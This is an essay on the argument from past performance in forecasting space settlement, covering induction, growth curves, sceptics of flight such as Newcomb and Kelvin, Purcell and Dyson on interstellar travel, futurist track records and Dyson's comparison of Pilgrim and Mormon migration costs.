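# The argument from past performance: forecasting humanity's long-run expansion from its historical record

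## What the argument from past performance says

The argument from past performance is the inference that humanity will manage some future feat because it has managed comparable feats, or kept up a relevant trend, in the past. It is often applied to space settlement, which means people living permanently away from Earth in communities that could survive without supplies from home. Nobody has built such a community, so forecasters have to reason from other evidence, very often the human record. People have crossed oceans, flown, and walked on the Moon, in some cases after experts had ruled the feat out. Top speeds, energy use, wealth and population have grown for centuries. Investors, engineers and demographers routinely reason this way, usually over years or decades. Forecasters of space settlement apply the same reasoning over centuries or longer, and most of the argument's problems come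 from that longer timescale.

### Three versions

The argument has three common versions, which draw on different parts of the past.

| Version | Premise about the past | Premise linking it to space | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Humans have repeatedly done things that others called impossible. | People now call space settlement impossible. | Humans will settle space. |
| Trend | Speed, energy use or wealth has grown at a steady rate for a long time. | Settlement becomes practical once that quantity reaches a certain level. | Growth will reach that level, in a year one can calculate. |
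| Precedent | Humans spread from Africa to every continent except Antarctica. | Space is a further place of the same kind. | Humans will spread there too. |

The linking premise is the weakest part of each row, and speakers often leave it out. In Do the Math's *Space Case* (2025), the physicist Tom Murphy, who thinks space settlement is a fantasy, published his correspondence with an unnamed astrophysicist who thinks it is certain. The astrophysicist argued from the track record that about 3.2 million years ago, some human ancestors must have thought it delusional to leave the trees and walk on two legs. Murphy answered that people have also doubted that humans would fly between treetops or live in underwater caves, and those doubters were right. Walking upright is a single success identified in hindsight, and a fair tally would also include the failures.

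Franco Cortese, in *Transhumanism, Technology, and Science*, makes a more modest use of the same record. He notes that nobody had landed on the Moon in 1968, which was no reason to think a landing technically infeasible. He concludes that history is a "fantastically poor indicator" of what will become feasible. This is a good reply to the argument that something is impossible because nobody has done it. But if history is a poor guide to feasibility, past triumphs over doubt are also a poor reason for optimism.

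Some writers extend the precedent version well beyond human migration. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) quotes one who expects the move off Earth to transform life as surely as the arrival of plants on land did. Plants did not plan or budget for that move, so the comparison is much more relevant to what life can do over geological time than to what a particular civilization will choose to do.

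### Feasible, likely, dated

People use all three versions to argue that settlement is feasible, that it is likely, or that it will happen around a particular date. Feasibility depends on physics and engineering. Likelihood also depends on whether anyone wants to go, whether somebody will pay, and whether civilization lasts long enough. Estimating a date also requires a rate of progress, so dates tend to come from the trend version. In 1968, for example, Freeman Dyson used economic growth to estimate when starships would become affordable.

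The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a way to argue from what is feasible to what is likely. His technological completion conjecture, as summarized in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, holds that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that physics allows if scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. Over thousands of years, much of the uncertainty is about whether those efforts will continue. The conjecture also concerns only capabilities, and a civilization could be able to settle other planets but never do so.

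Murphy's correspondent, an astrophysicist, did not accept this proviso. He cited an old philosophical idea, the principle of plenitude, and held that everything the laws of nature do not forbid will happen. Murphy replied that a digital photograph of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels in ordinary 24-bit color can take about 10 to the power of 21.7 million different forms. Physics permits all of them, but a universe whose stars burn for perhaps 100 trillion years is too short-lived for more than a tiny fraction to occur. This refutes the principle, at least for a finite universe. The astrophysicist fell back on an infinite multiverse, which does not help forecast the future of people on this Earth. Murphy's reply is weaker against settlement in particular, because people pursue what they want rather than choosing projects at random from everything physically possible, and a fair number of them want settlement.

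### Other grounds for thinking a thing feasible

The human record is one of several grounds for believing that people could do something new. LessWrong's *Space Exploration and Colonization*, an index of threads on an online forum, includes a 2019 question from a contributor named Ruby about why it is valuable to know whether space colonization is feasible. Related discussion on the forum that year produced a list of four grounds:

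- The laws of physics say it should be possible.
- Nature has done it, so intelligent beings should eventually manage it too.
- A proof of concept exists.
- People have done it already.

The last of these is a record of human performance at the feat in question, and no such record exists for space settlement. The argument from past performance uses other feats instead, so it needs evidence that they are comparable. A proof of concept is also a past event, but it requires only one success, not a trend or success rate. Crews have lived for long periods on the International Space Station with supplies from Earth, which proves that people can live in orbit but doesn't test self-sufficiency. Murphy suggests that people have demonstrated perhaps 0.1% of the necessary technology, but he also offers 0.01% and 0.001% as alternatives, so the figure is a guess. The appeals to physics and to nature do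 not depend on what humans have achieved.

In practice, forecasters combine the historical record with other grounds, such as physics. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) calculated what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that humans could ever reach. His plan is to take the planet Mercury apart, build a swarm of mirrors around the Sun from the material, and use the energy to launch the probes. If each probe carried a 30-gram payload, about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough. The calculation rests on physics, but two of its premises rest on the record. One is that humans can eventually copy whatever nature does, including the acorn, which is a solar-powered factory for making acorns. The other is that people can automate the whole job, because automation is "something we're really good at". Without automation, the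 size of the work would again be a barrier. Armstrong also warns against the usual precedent, the European age of exploration, which is the model for the picture of settlers hopping from star to star. He thinks launching everywhere at once makes more sense.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites this work as a striking example of exploratory engineering, the practice of setting out a detailed and plausible route to a technology that does not yet exist. It gives less weight to bare comparisons with biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but on its own this is weak evidence about machines, since an opponent can always answer with a different comparison. The argument from past performance has the same weakness, because the choice of reference class, the set of past cases to count the new one among, largely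 determines the answer.

### Beckstead's review of interstellar colonization

In 2014 Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, spent 36 hours reviewing the evidence on whether humans will eventually be able to colonize other stars. He read the books, papers and articles he could find and interviewed Anders Sandberg, Geoffrey Landis, Robert Zubrin, and the science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom he sought out as the most credible sceptic. He divides the project into six steps. Humans would have to attempt it, load a ship with what a civilization needs, accelerate it, keep enough of the cargo intact on the way, slow down, and build a civilization on arrival.

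For most of the obstacles, Beckstead found a proposed solution, such as spinning the ship to replace gravity or adding shielding against radiation. He was least sure of the final step, building an industrial civilization at the destination. Stross thought that such a civilization probably needs at least a billion people, which makes it doubtful that a small founding party would be enough. Beckstead answered that advanced AI and robotics could do the building, and Stross agreed that with such machines humans would probably reach the stars. A reader of the review objected that if seven things each had a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one would is 52%. Beckstead replied that the risks are not independent, since a civilization capable of building in a hostile star system could probably also keep its equipment working during the voyage. He concluded that the best-informed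 people expect interstellar colonization to become possible, and that their reasons made sense to him.

He also considered whether a selection effect had distorted this body of opinion by leaving out sceptics. He had found no book or academic paper arguing that interstellar colonization is impossible, and perhaps only enthusiasts write books about it. He thought this could be only part of the explanation, because the sceptical journalism he read was poor, and if sceptics had better arguments, somebody would probably have published them. That is reasonable, but the literature consists of only a few books and papers, so the absence of better sceptical arguments from it is weak evidence that there are none.

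Stross estimated that accelerating a 2,000-kilogram capsule to a tenth of the speed of light and stopping it again would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, or about five days of the world's electricity production in 2007. In the review, Beckstead noted that energy production and economic productivity have long grown exponentially, and that such a trip would become much more affordable if this growth continued long enough. He thought energy production could rise a hundredfold before the waste heat that Murphy had calculated became a problem. Landis, who described the growth argument to him, added that exponential trends do not last forever.

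Beckstead also assumed that the future would resemble the past. He posed his question for unlimited time and "business as usual", by which he meant no major catastrophes and no unexpected reversals of global trends. He noted that people who expect ecological limits to end innovation within a century or two would reject this assumption. His conclusion is therefore that humans will be able to colonize the stars if the world goes on much as it has.

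"Much as it has" can mean several things. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes continuity in the state of civilization, continuity in its trends, and continuity in how the trends themselves change. World population, for example, is growing at a decreasing rate. If its current state continues, population stays where it is. If the yearly increase stays constant, population rises indefinitely. If the increase keeps shrinking by the same amount each year, it reaches zero, after which population may fall. The paper also observes that forecasts of very different futures can extend current trends, since some forecasts of catastrophe extrapolate environmental damage and some forecasts of radical technological transformation extrapolate Moore's law, the long-run rise in computer hardware performance.

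Beckstead was interested in the question because of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority now. He and Bostrom had both argued for reducing the risk of human extinction, partly because a species that spread among the stars could be far larger and last far longer. Bostrom's more cautious estimate assumed 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, with 10¹⁰ people living around each. That makes 10²³ people at a time, ten trillion times as many as one planet of ten billion. Some critics had objected that there was no reasonable chance of colonizing space. Beckstead did not think the case for prioritizing the far future depended on colonization, though population estimates this large do.

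The longtermist argument multiplies the size of the possible future by the probability of reaching it, so it needs no date, but feasibility alone is not quite enough. The probability can be small when the numbers are this large, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10²³ people still gives an expected 10²⁰. Getting even that probability from the review requires allowing for the possibility that business as usual fails and the possibility that nobody makes the attempt.

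### Why the future should resemble the past

Every version of the argument is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In 1739, and again in 1748, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies such inferences. Bread has nourished people so far, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Our expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot prove the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from experience already assumes it. Hume thought people make inductions out of habit rather than reason, but he did not suggest that they stop.

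Hume's doubt applies equally to predicting that the sun will rise, so it gives no special reason to distrust forecasts of space settlement. A problem posed by the 20th-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman is more useful to a forecaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains it with emeralds. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore equally support predicting that the first emerald examined after *t* will be green and predicting that it will be blue. One can invent infinitely many predicates of this kind, so even if we assume that the future resembles the past, a forecaster still has to say in which respect.

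Goodman's own solution was that when two hypotheses fit the past evidence equally well, we favor the one whose terms are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more often in earlier predictions. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue". This explains how people choose between hypotheses, but it does little to show whether their choice is right.

### Three curves through the same data

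Forecasters of growth meet Goodman's problem without any invented words. Three standard curves describe a growing quantity *x* at time *t*:

- Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate *r*, so the doubling time never changes: *x* = *x*₀e^(*rt*), where *x*₀ is the starting value.
- Hyperbolic growth speeds up as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case the percentage rate is proportional to size: *x* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant and *T* is the finite date at which the curve reaches infinity.
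- Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling *K*: *x* = *K*/(1 + *A*e^(−*rt*)), where *A* fixes the starting point.

Suppose a quantity is 100 at first, 110 after ten years and 121 after twenty. The table gives one curve of each type, with values rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 |
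|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 100e^(0.00953*t*) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 | 673 |
| Hyperbolic: 11,524/(115.24 − *t*) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 177 | 756 | none |
| Logistic: 300/(1 + 2e^(−0.0151*t*)) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 155 | 208 | 273 |

All three curves match the measurements. Thirty years past the last data point they still roughly agree, with forecasts between 155 and 177. By year 100 the highest is more than three times the lowest, and in year 115 the hyperbola reaches infinity and gives no forecast after that. The horizon, or how far a forecast reaches beyond the data, matters more here than the quality of the fit. Better measurements would help somewhat. The exponential curve grows by 10% in each of the first two decades, the hyperbola by 9.5% and then 10.5%, and the logistic by 10.3% and then 9.7%, so an error of one unit in each reading is enough to hide the difference.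 The logistic ceiling is also nearly arbitrary, since 400 or 1,000 fits the three measurements just as well as 300 does.

### Local facts

If the data cannot determine the curve, the choice has to rest on something else. John Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that every good induction is licensed by facts about its particular subject matter, and that no universal rule licenses any of them. In his words, "All induction is local". He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The bismuth inference is so secure that chemists need only a few samples, because samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. The wax inference is fragile because "wax" is a family name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even the fact about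 elements has exceptions, since sulfur comes in several forms with different melting points.

The obvious objection is that people learn the licensing facts by induction too, and those inductions need licenses of their own. In his later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton concedes that this creates something like a regress, a counterpart to Hume's problem. The regress matters more to philosophers than to forecasters, who can check whether a growing quantity has a ceiling without first answering Hume, just as a chemist can check whether a sample is an element.

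On Norton's view, the strength of each version of the argument depends on whether its past cases are more like samples of bismuth, which all melt at the same temperature, or samples of wax, which don't. "Feats that people called impossible" look a good deal like wax. They are grouped together because somebody doubted them, and a mistake about aircraft in 1900 is not a property that aircraft share with space habitats. In *Levels of Faith*, on Do the Math, Murphy complains that enthusiasts treat the many unprecedented developments of the last 10,000 years as a precedent for the next one. A trend is more like bismuth, but only while the process that produces it stays the same.

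Murphy uses his own age as an illustration. He had lived 20,556 days when he wrote the essay. That record is a good reason to expect him to live one more day but no reason to expect a million more, because what we know about human bodies from tens of billions of other lives overrides it over the longer period.

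## Achievements that sceptics had called impossible

The argument from past performance usually starts with aircraft or rockets. Experts said heavier-than-air machines would never fly, and a few years later people were flying them. In 1920 the *New York Times* mocked the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum, and printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. By this reasoning, the experts who now doubt space settlement are probably wrong too.

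The British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made the idea into a rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which began as a series of essays for *Playboy*, according to Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*. Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. He attributed many of the bad forecasts to "failures of nerve", in which the forecaster has the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. One of his examples was the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. In the chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke says that the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print when Newcomb "proved" that flight was impossible.

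"Very probably wrong" is a claim about proportions, so a few embarrassing examples can't establish it. It depends on what the sceptics said and how many other sceptics were right.

### What Newcomb and Kelvin said about flight

Newcomb wrote against the argument from past performance in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901. He predicted that anyone who denied the possibility of flight would hear about earlier philosophers who had wrongly declared things impossible. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference when people have long sought the wonder in question and never found it. He compared flight to squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Mathematicians tried to do these for thousands of years, solved much harder problems in the meantime, and eventually proved that these three had no solution.

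He returned to the subject in a second article, in *The Independent*, of October 22, 1903, two weeks after an aircraft built by Samuel Langley had crashed and eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. The preface to Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy* gives that article as the main source of the book's chapter on flying machines. In the chapter, Newcomb makes several separate arguments:

- **Scale.** If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight rises eightfold and its wing area only fourfold. Support per unit of weight therefore falls in proportion to length, so the smallest machine has the best chance. In 1901 he had expected the first successful flyer to be a watchmaker's work, carrying nothing heavier than an insect.
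- **The pilot.** A bird has its own brain and nerves, but a machine has to carry a man of about 150 pounds to steer it. Birds therefore do not prove that people can fly.
- **Landing.** Speed alone holds the machine up. Newcomb could not see how a pilot would slow down without falling.
- **Breakdowns.** A steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes, while a flying machine drops.

In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Simon Newcomb concluded that nobody could build a practical machine for flying long distances from the materials, mechanisms and power sources then known. He thought this was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He allowed for exceptions, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel together with a new form of force, or a way to reverse gravity. He also thought that an airship at least 200 feet in diameter was a better prospect than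 any winged machine.

Newcomb was less dismissive than Clarke's account suggests, at least about the distant future. Todayinsci quotes the 1903 article as saying that the 20th century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents much faster than a bird. In the book, the same prospect is only "not impossible".

Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the day, gave little argument for his doubts about flight. When B. F. S. Baden-Powell, who was trying to revive the Aeronautical Society, wrote to him, Kelvin replied that he had "not a molecule of faith" in flight, according to the University of Houston. In a newspaper interview in April 1902, he said that no balloon or aeroplane would ever be practically successful. He argued that no motive power could drive a balloon through the air, but gave no reason for ruling out aeroplanes. A *New York Times*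 editorial of October 9, 1903 predicted that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years, and the Wrights flew 69 days later.

### Where Newcomb went wrong

Newcomb worded his claim carefully, but it still proved wrong. The Wrights' longest flight on December 17, 1903 covered only 852 feet, so it did not yet disprove his claim, which was about long distances. But in October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in a machine of wood, cloth and wire with a gasoline engine, which required no new material or force. Newcomb's book, published the next year, still contained the claim.

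Newcomb's law of scale was correct, but it compares two machines of the same design. He admitted this after Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that an inventor could change the design instead of enlarging it. Lift also rises with speed, and Newcomb had worked out that a flat wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, so by his own figures lift was available. The main remaining problem was landing. Newcomb wrote that not even the most imaginative inventor had a workable solution on paper, but the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already made about 2,000 glides by the time he died in a crash in 1896, so Clarke's verdict on Newcomb seems fair.

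Newcomb argued from the historical record that people almost never solve a problem on which their predecessors have failed, unless they discover some means that their predecessors had no idea of. Flight arguably fits this rule. George Cayley, who worked out the principles of the aeroplane in the early 19th century, had no engine light enough to drive one, but gasoline engines had solved this problem by 1903. Newcomb considered only steam engines and electric batteries. If he had asked what recent inventors had that earlier ones lacked, his own rule might have given him the right answer.

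He also claimed that a wise person in 1800, asked to imagine the coming century, would have predicted flying machines but not the steamship, railway, telegraph or telephone. This is an exaggeration, since John Fitch had run a steamboat on the Delaware River in 1787. Still, many of the great successes of the past had never been famously called impossible, so we can learn little from them about how often people achieve things that had been.

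*Scientific American*'s "Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight" quoted Newcomb's sentence against him a few years after he wrote it, making him the kind of warning example he had described in 1901.

### Purcell's calculation and Dyson's reply

The physicist Edward Purcell was a sceptic of interstellar travel comparable to Newcomb, but his case turns out differently. In *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space* (1960), a lecture to the staff of Brookhaven National Laboratory, he worked through a round trip to a place 12 light-years away in a ship that reaches 99% of the speed of light. The ship returns after 28 years have passed on Earth, while its crew have aged ten years. Purcell accepted the relativity behind these figures but objected to the fuel the trip would require.

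A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant out behind it, and the laws of mechanics fix how much it needs:

*M*₀/*M*₁ = ((*c* + *v*)/(*c* − *v*))^(*c*/2*u*)

Here *M*₀ is the mass at the start, *M*₁ the mass left at the end, *v* the speed gained, *u* the speed of the exhaust and *c* the speed of light. Perfect fusion of hydrogen into helium gives an exhaust speed of about *c*/8, so to reach 0.99*c* the ship must start with about 1.6 billion times its final mass. The best conceivable fuel is an equal mixture of matter and antimatter, which turns entirely into radiation, so *u* = *c* and *M*₀/*M*₁ falls to 14. But a round trip requires the ship to speed up and stop twice, which raises the ratio to 14⁴, or about 40,000. A ten-ton payload therefore needs a 400,000-ton rocket, half of it antimatter. Near takeoff the engine would emit about 10¹⁸ watts of gamma rays, more power than the whole Earth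 receives from the Sun, and Purcell remarked that the problem was shielding the Earth rather than the payload.

He then said that people who talked seriously about living space among the stars were talking nonsense, and that traveling around the universe in space suits belonged back "on the cereal box". He twice made an exception for travel within the solar system but did not discuss it, so his lecture is no evidence either way about settling Mars or building habitats in orbit.

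Dyson replied in *Interstellar Transport* (1968) that Purcell had correctly shown round trips to other stars in about ten years to be impossible, but had not ruled out slower one-way trips. Dyson sketched two ships propelled by exploding hydrogen bombs. The cautious design was about 20 kilometers across, could carry a town of 20,000 people and had a mission velocity of 1,000 kilometers per second, enough to cover a parsec (3.26 light-years) in 1,000 years. The optimistic design was smaller and ten times as fast. Each would weigh only about four times as much at launch as when empty.

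Purcell's own formula shows why he and Dyson disagreed so little about physics. With Purcell's perfect fusion rocket, a ship must start with about 1.3 times its final mass to reach 10,000 kilometers per second, and 1.7 times if it also has to stop. The required mass grows exponentially with speed, so traveling thirty times more slowly removes nearly all of the obstacle. Dyson's travel times are too short, however, for a ship that stops at its destination. He defined mission velocity as the sum of all speeding up and slowing down, so such a ship would cruise at half that figure. His faster ship would take about 260 years to reach Alpha Centauri, not 130.

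Purcell had a sound result about fast return journeys, but he wrongly dismissed all interstellar travel because of it. The result also assumes that the ship carries its own fuel, which a craft pushed by a laser beam from home would not have to do. Within those limits it still holds, because it follows from the conservation of energy and momentum, whereas Newcomb's "demonstration" rested largely on his not seeing how anyone could land. When someone cites a refuted sceptic, it therefore helps to know which claim later events refuted and what that claim rested on. Most current doubts about space settlement concern engineering, cost, ecology or motive, which makes them more like Newcomb's doubts than Purcell's. They could turn out to be wrong for similar reasons, but the resemblance does not make that likely.

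### The failures that nobody remembers

Newcomb also mentioned a case in which the sceptics were right. In the late 19th century the US Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd, and more cautious people thought it worth a try. Few people now tell this story or use it to show that scientists who call things impossible are usually right. The same is true of a proposed balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin shell, which Newcomb dismissed because no known material would withstand the pressure.

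People are more likely to remember the proposals that succeeded after experts called them impossible than the ones that failed, and this selection effect can be large. As an invented example, suppose that over a century experts declare 1,000 proposals impossible and 50 succeed anyway. If people still talk about 40 of the successes, because they changed the world, and about 10 of the 950 failures, then 80% of the remembered proposals succeeded, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

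| Group | Proposals | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doubted proposals | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Those people still talk about | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Those that break no law of physics | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| Those that break no law of physics and got decades of funded work | 80 | 40 | 50% |

Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will conclude that doubted ideas usually succeed, even if most fail, because people remember successes far more often than failures. If 95% of doubted ideas fail, and people remember 80% of the successes and about 1% of the failures, a success is 76 times as likely to be remembered as a failure. The remembered odds of success are then 4 to 1, and dividing them by 76 gives the true odds of 1 to 19. For real history, nobody knows how much more likely successes are to be remembered, so the true odds can't be recovered this way.

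Showing that experts doubted every great achievement also doesn't help, because doubted ideas could still nearly always fail. The share of successes that experts doubted differs from the share of doubted ideas that succeed. Clarke's rule is about the second share, but his examples are evidence about the first. Isaac Asimov later proposed an exception to the rule. He thought that when the public takes up an idea with great fervor and the elderly scientists denounce it, the scientists are probably right.

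The lower rows of the table show that even with a complete record, a forecaster would have to choose which cases to count. Space settlement breaks no law of physics, so perpetual motion machines do not belong in its reference class. Removing proposals that break physical laws raises the rate from 5% to 17%. Counting only the proposals that received decades of funding raises it to 50%, but this step is suspect because funders tend to stick with projects that are already working. A forecaster in 1900 could not have known which ideas would attract decades of funding. The sorting has to use only what people knew when they made the forecast.

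A proper reference class for space settlement would consist of large engineering projects that were proposed in advance, that physics allowed, and that informed critics doubted for stated reasons. The forecaster would have to select them without regard to how they turned out. The class would include powered flight and the Moon landing, but also commercial fusion power, towns on the sea floor, and the orbital colonies that the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. Each case would also need a deadline, because without one, a project that has not yet succeeded, such as fusion, could never be counted as a failure.

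On Do the Math, Murphy complains that people treat a warning as false because it has not come true yet, even when too little time has passed to judge it. Hopes can also be judged too early. Some of the 950 failures in the table may still succeed. A tally taken in 1900 would have counted flight against the optimists.

### Murphy and the astrophysicist

In Murphy's correspondence with an astrophysicist in November 2025, both men relied on a historical record, but neither had counted the cases in it. The astrophysicist, who wrote first, said that space settlement was the most certain protection against almost every threat to human existence, and in the long run the only one. He accused academic sceptics of moral short-sightedness and cited the human ancestors who supposedly thought it delusional to leave the trees.

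That example provides almost no evidence. Walking upright evolved by natural selection over a very long time. Nobody proposed it as a project for others to reject, and nobody knows whether any early hominin had such doubts, so it does not belong among the achievements that sceptics called impossible. The date is also wrong. The astrophysicist put the doubters at about 3.2 million years ago, but footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania show that hominins were already walking upright more than 400,000 years before that.

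His other argument was the principle of plenitude, which Murphy answered with his count of possible digital photographs. Murphy first gave the count as 10¹⁵⁵, which was far too low, but the error did not affect his argument, because a machine that made one picture every nanosecond until the last stars burned out would produce only about 3 × 10³⁰. He added on Do the Math that he had not said "never", only that some events are extremely improbable.

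This kind of arithmetic has little bearing on any particular proposal. Someone could have used it against aircraft in 1900, when physics also permitted vastly more things than could ever occur. Flight differed from Murphy's example of a castle held up by rockets and propellers because many people wanted to fly and gliders and engines were improving, and counting possibilities doesn't account for either difference. Murphy's broader claim that the vast majority of such speculations never materialize is empirical and probably true, but he supports it by inviting his opponent to think of examples, as Clarke did for the opposite conclusion.

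Murphy also uses precedents when they suit him. He notes that every past civilization has fallen and that a betting person would expect ours to fall too. He then wonders whether civilizations are separate cases or branches of a single experiment that is still running. He is right to wonder, and optimists should be equally careful about counting aircraft, rockets and Moon landings as independent successes, since they share much of their science, industry and funding.

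His most useful suggestion was that somebody run a self-supporting colony for decades on Mount Everest or ten meters under the sea, which would make him easier to persuade, though still far from convinced. Both places are far more forgiving than Mars. A success there would be better evidence about space settlement than any number of stories about mistaken experts, because it would test the self-sufficiency that settlement requires.

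### Scoring the futurists

Lists of predictions partly avoid the problem that people forget failed forecasts, because the failures stay on the list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. The list included permanent bases on the Moon and inhabited undersea installations. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel assess the list, and it judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were good, while every other field scored below 50%. Albright attributed the difference to sustained trends in the technologies underlying computers, which forecasters could extrapolate.

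In a larger exercise, the forecasting consultancy Arb Research extracted predictions by the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, published the results in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous |
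|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% |

*The Shape of the Future*, The Harvard Crimson's 1963 review of Clarke's book, found most recent predictions "unaccountably timid" in retrospect. Clarke was not timid, and 44% of his predictions proved right. Karnofsky thought the overall record respectable for predictions made decades ahead. But a 44% success rate can't be judged without a baseline, because it would be impressive for long shots and poor for things that most informed people already expected.

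Later in 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu disagreed with Karnofsky in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, arguing that the graders had given credit for vague or wrong predictions. When he scored other well-known futurists himself, several got 10% or less, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil at about 7%. Luu marked strictly, so a prediction that came true in substance but missed its date could count as a failure. The gap between 7% and 44% reflects both different forecasters and different rules, and nobody can say how much each contributes.

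Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the wider literature on forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He found that most old forecasts are too imprecise to score, that few come with probabilities, and that there is usually no way to tell how hard the questions were. He concluded that the historical record provides little evidence about how accurate careful long-range forecasting can be.

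These projects also mainly scored predictions of what would happen. None of them took a list of things that experts had declared impossible and counted how many were later done, which is the figure Clarke's rule depends on.

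## Earlier human migrations as a precedent for settling space

Migration has more in common with space settlement than aircraft or telephones do. The Pilgrims who crossed the Atlantic in 1620 left home, traveled a long way in bad conditions and stayed for good, and space settlers would have to do the same. In *Pilgrim Fathers, Mormon Pioneers, and Space Colonists*, a 1977 talk published in 1978, Freeman Dyson estimated what the Pilgrim and Mormon migrations had cost the people who made them, and asked whether settling space could cost as little.

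### Counting the cost in years of work

Brigham Young, who led the Mormons across the plains to Utah, kept detailed accounts. In 1845 he put the cost of outfitting a family of five at about $250, covering a wagon, oxen, cows, a thousand pounds of flour, a rifle and a tent. In the main crossing of 1848, 1,891 people took 623 wagons. Dyson estimated the total cost at $150,000, roughly the price of 623 of Young's outfits.

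The cost of the Mayflower expedition is less well documented. William Bradford, the governor of the Plymouth colony, quoted a letter from the man in charge of provisions, who had £1,500 of expenses to meet. Dyson took this as the minimum cost. For a maximum, he used a 1626 agreement in which the colonists paid £1,800 to buy out the investors who had stayed at home. He assumed that the investors had not lost money and had paid at least half of the original cost, which put the total at no more than £3,600. He settled on £2,500, which he thought could hardly be wrong by a factor of two.

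To convert these sums, Dyson used a history of English building wages and prices by Ernest Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins. By prices, £1 in 1620 was worth about $67 in 1976. By wages, it was worth about $2,500 in 1975, because a building worker earned 8 to 12 pence a day in 1620 and at least $9.63 an hour in New York in 1975. Dyson preferred wages because he wanted to compare human effort. He then calculated how many years an average earner would have had to save his entire income to take his family along.

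He adapted two schemes for the space settlers from *The High Frontier* (1977), by his friend Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist. In the first, the US government builds Island One, an orbiting city for 10,000 people. In the second, 23 people pool their savings and leave for the asteroid belt.

| | Mayflower | Mormons | Island One | Asteroid homestead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1620 | 1847 | 1990 or later | 2000 or later |
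| People | 103 | 1,891 | 10,000 | 23 |
| Tons carried per person | 1.8 | 2 | 360 | 2 |
| Total cost (1975 dollars) | $6 million | $15 million | $96 billion | $1 million |
| Cost per person (1975 dollars) | $60,000 | $8,000 | $9.6 million | $40,000 |
| Years of work per family | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1,500 | 6 |

We can check Dyson's estimates of the years of work without an exchange rate by dividing the old costs by the old wages. At 250 working days a year, this gives 5 to 7 years for a Mayflower family and 1.6 to 2.4 for a Mormon one. Dyson's figures are a little high, but he was right that the Mayflower cost a family about three times as many years of work.

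He thought this difference decided how each group paid. The Mormons paid their own way, because a dedicated person with some help can save two or three years' income. The Plymouth colonists borrowed, because nobody with a family to feed can save seven years' income, and they needed 28 years to clear the debt. Ordinary people can no longer finance a migration themselves once its cost passes a point somewhere between two and seven years of work per family.

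Island One is far beyond that point. Only a government could build it, and because a government cannot risk being blamed for deaths, it would spend heavily on safety. Dyson concluded that only the asteroid homestead, with a few volunteers making a one-way trip at their own risk, resembles the earlier migrations.

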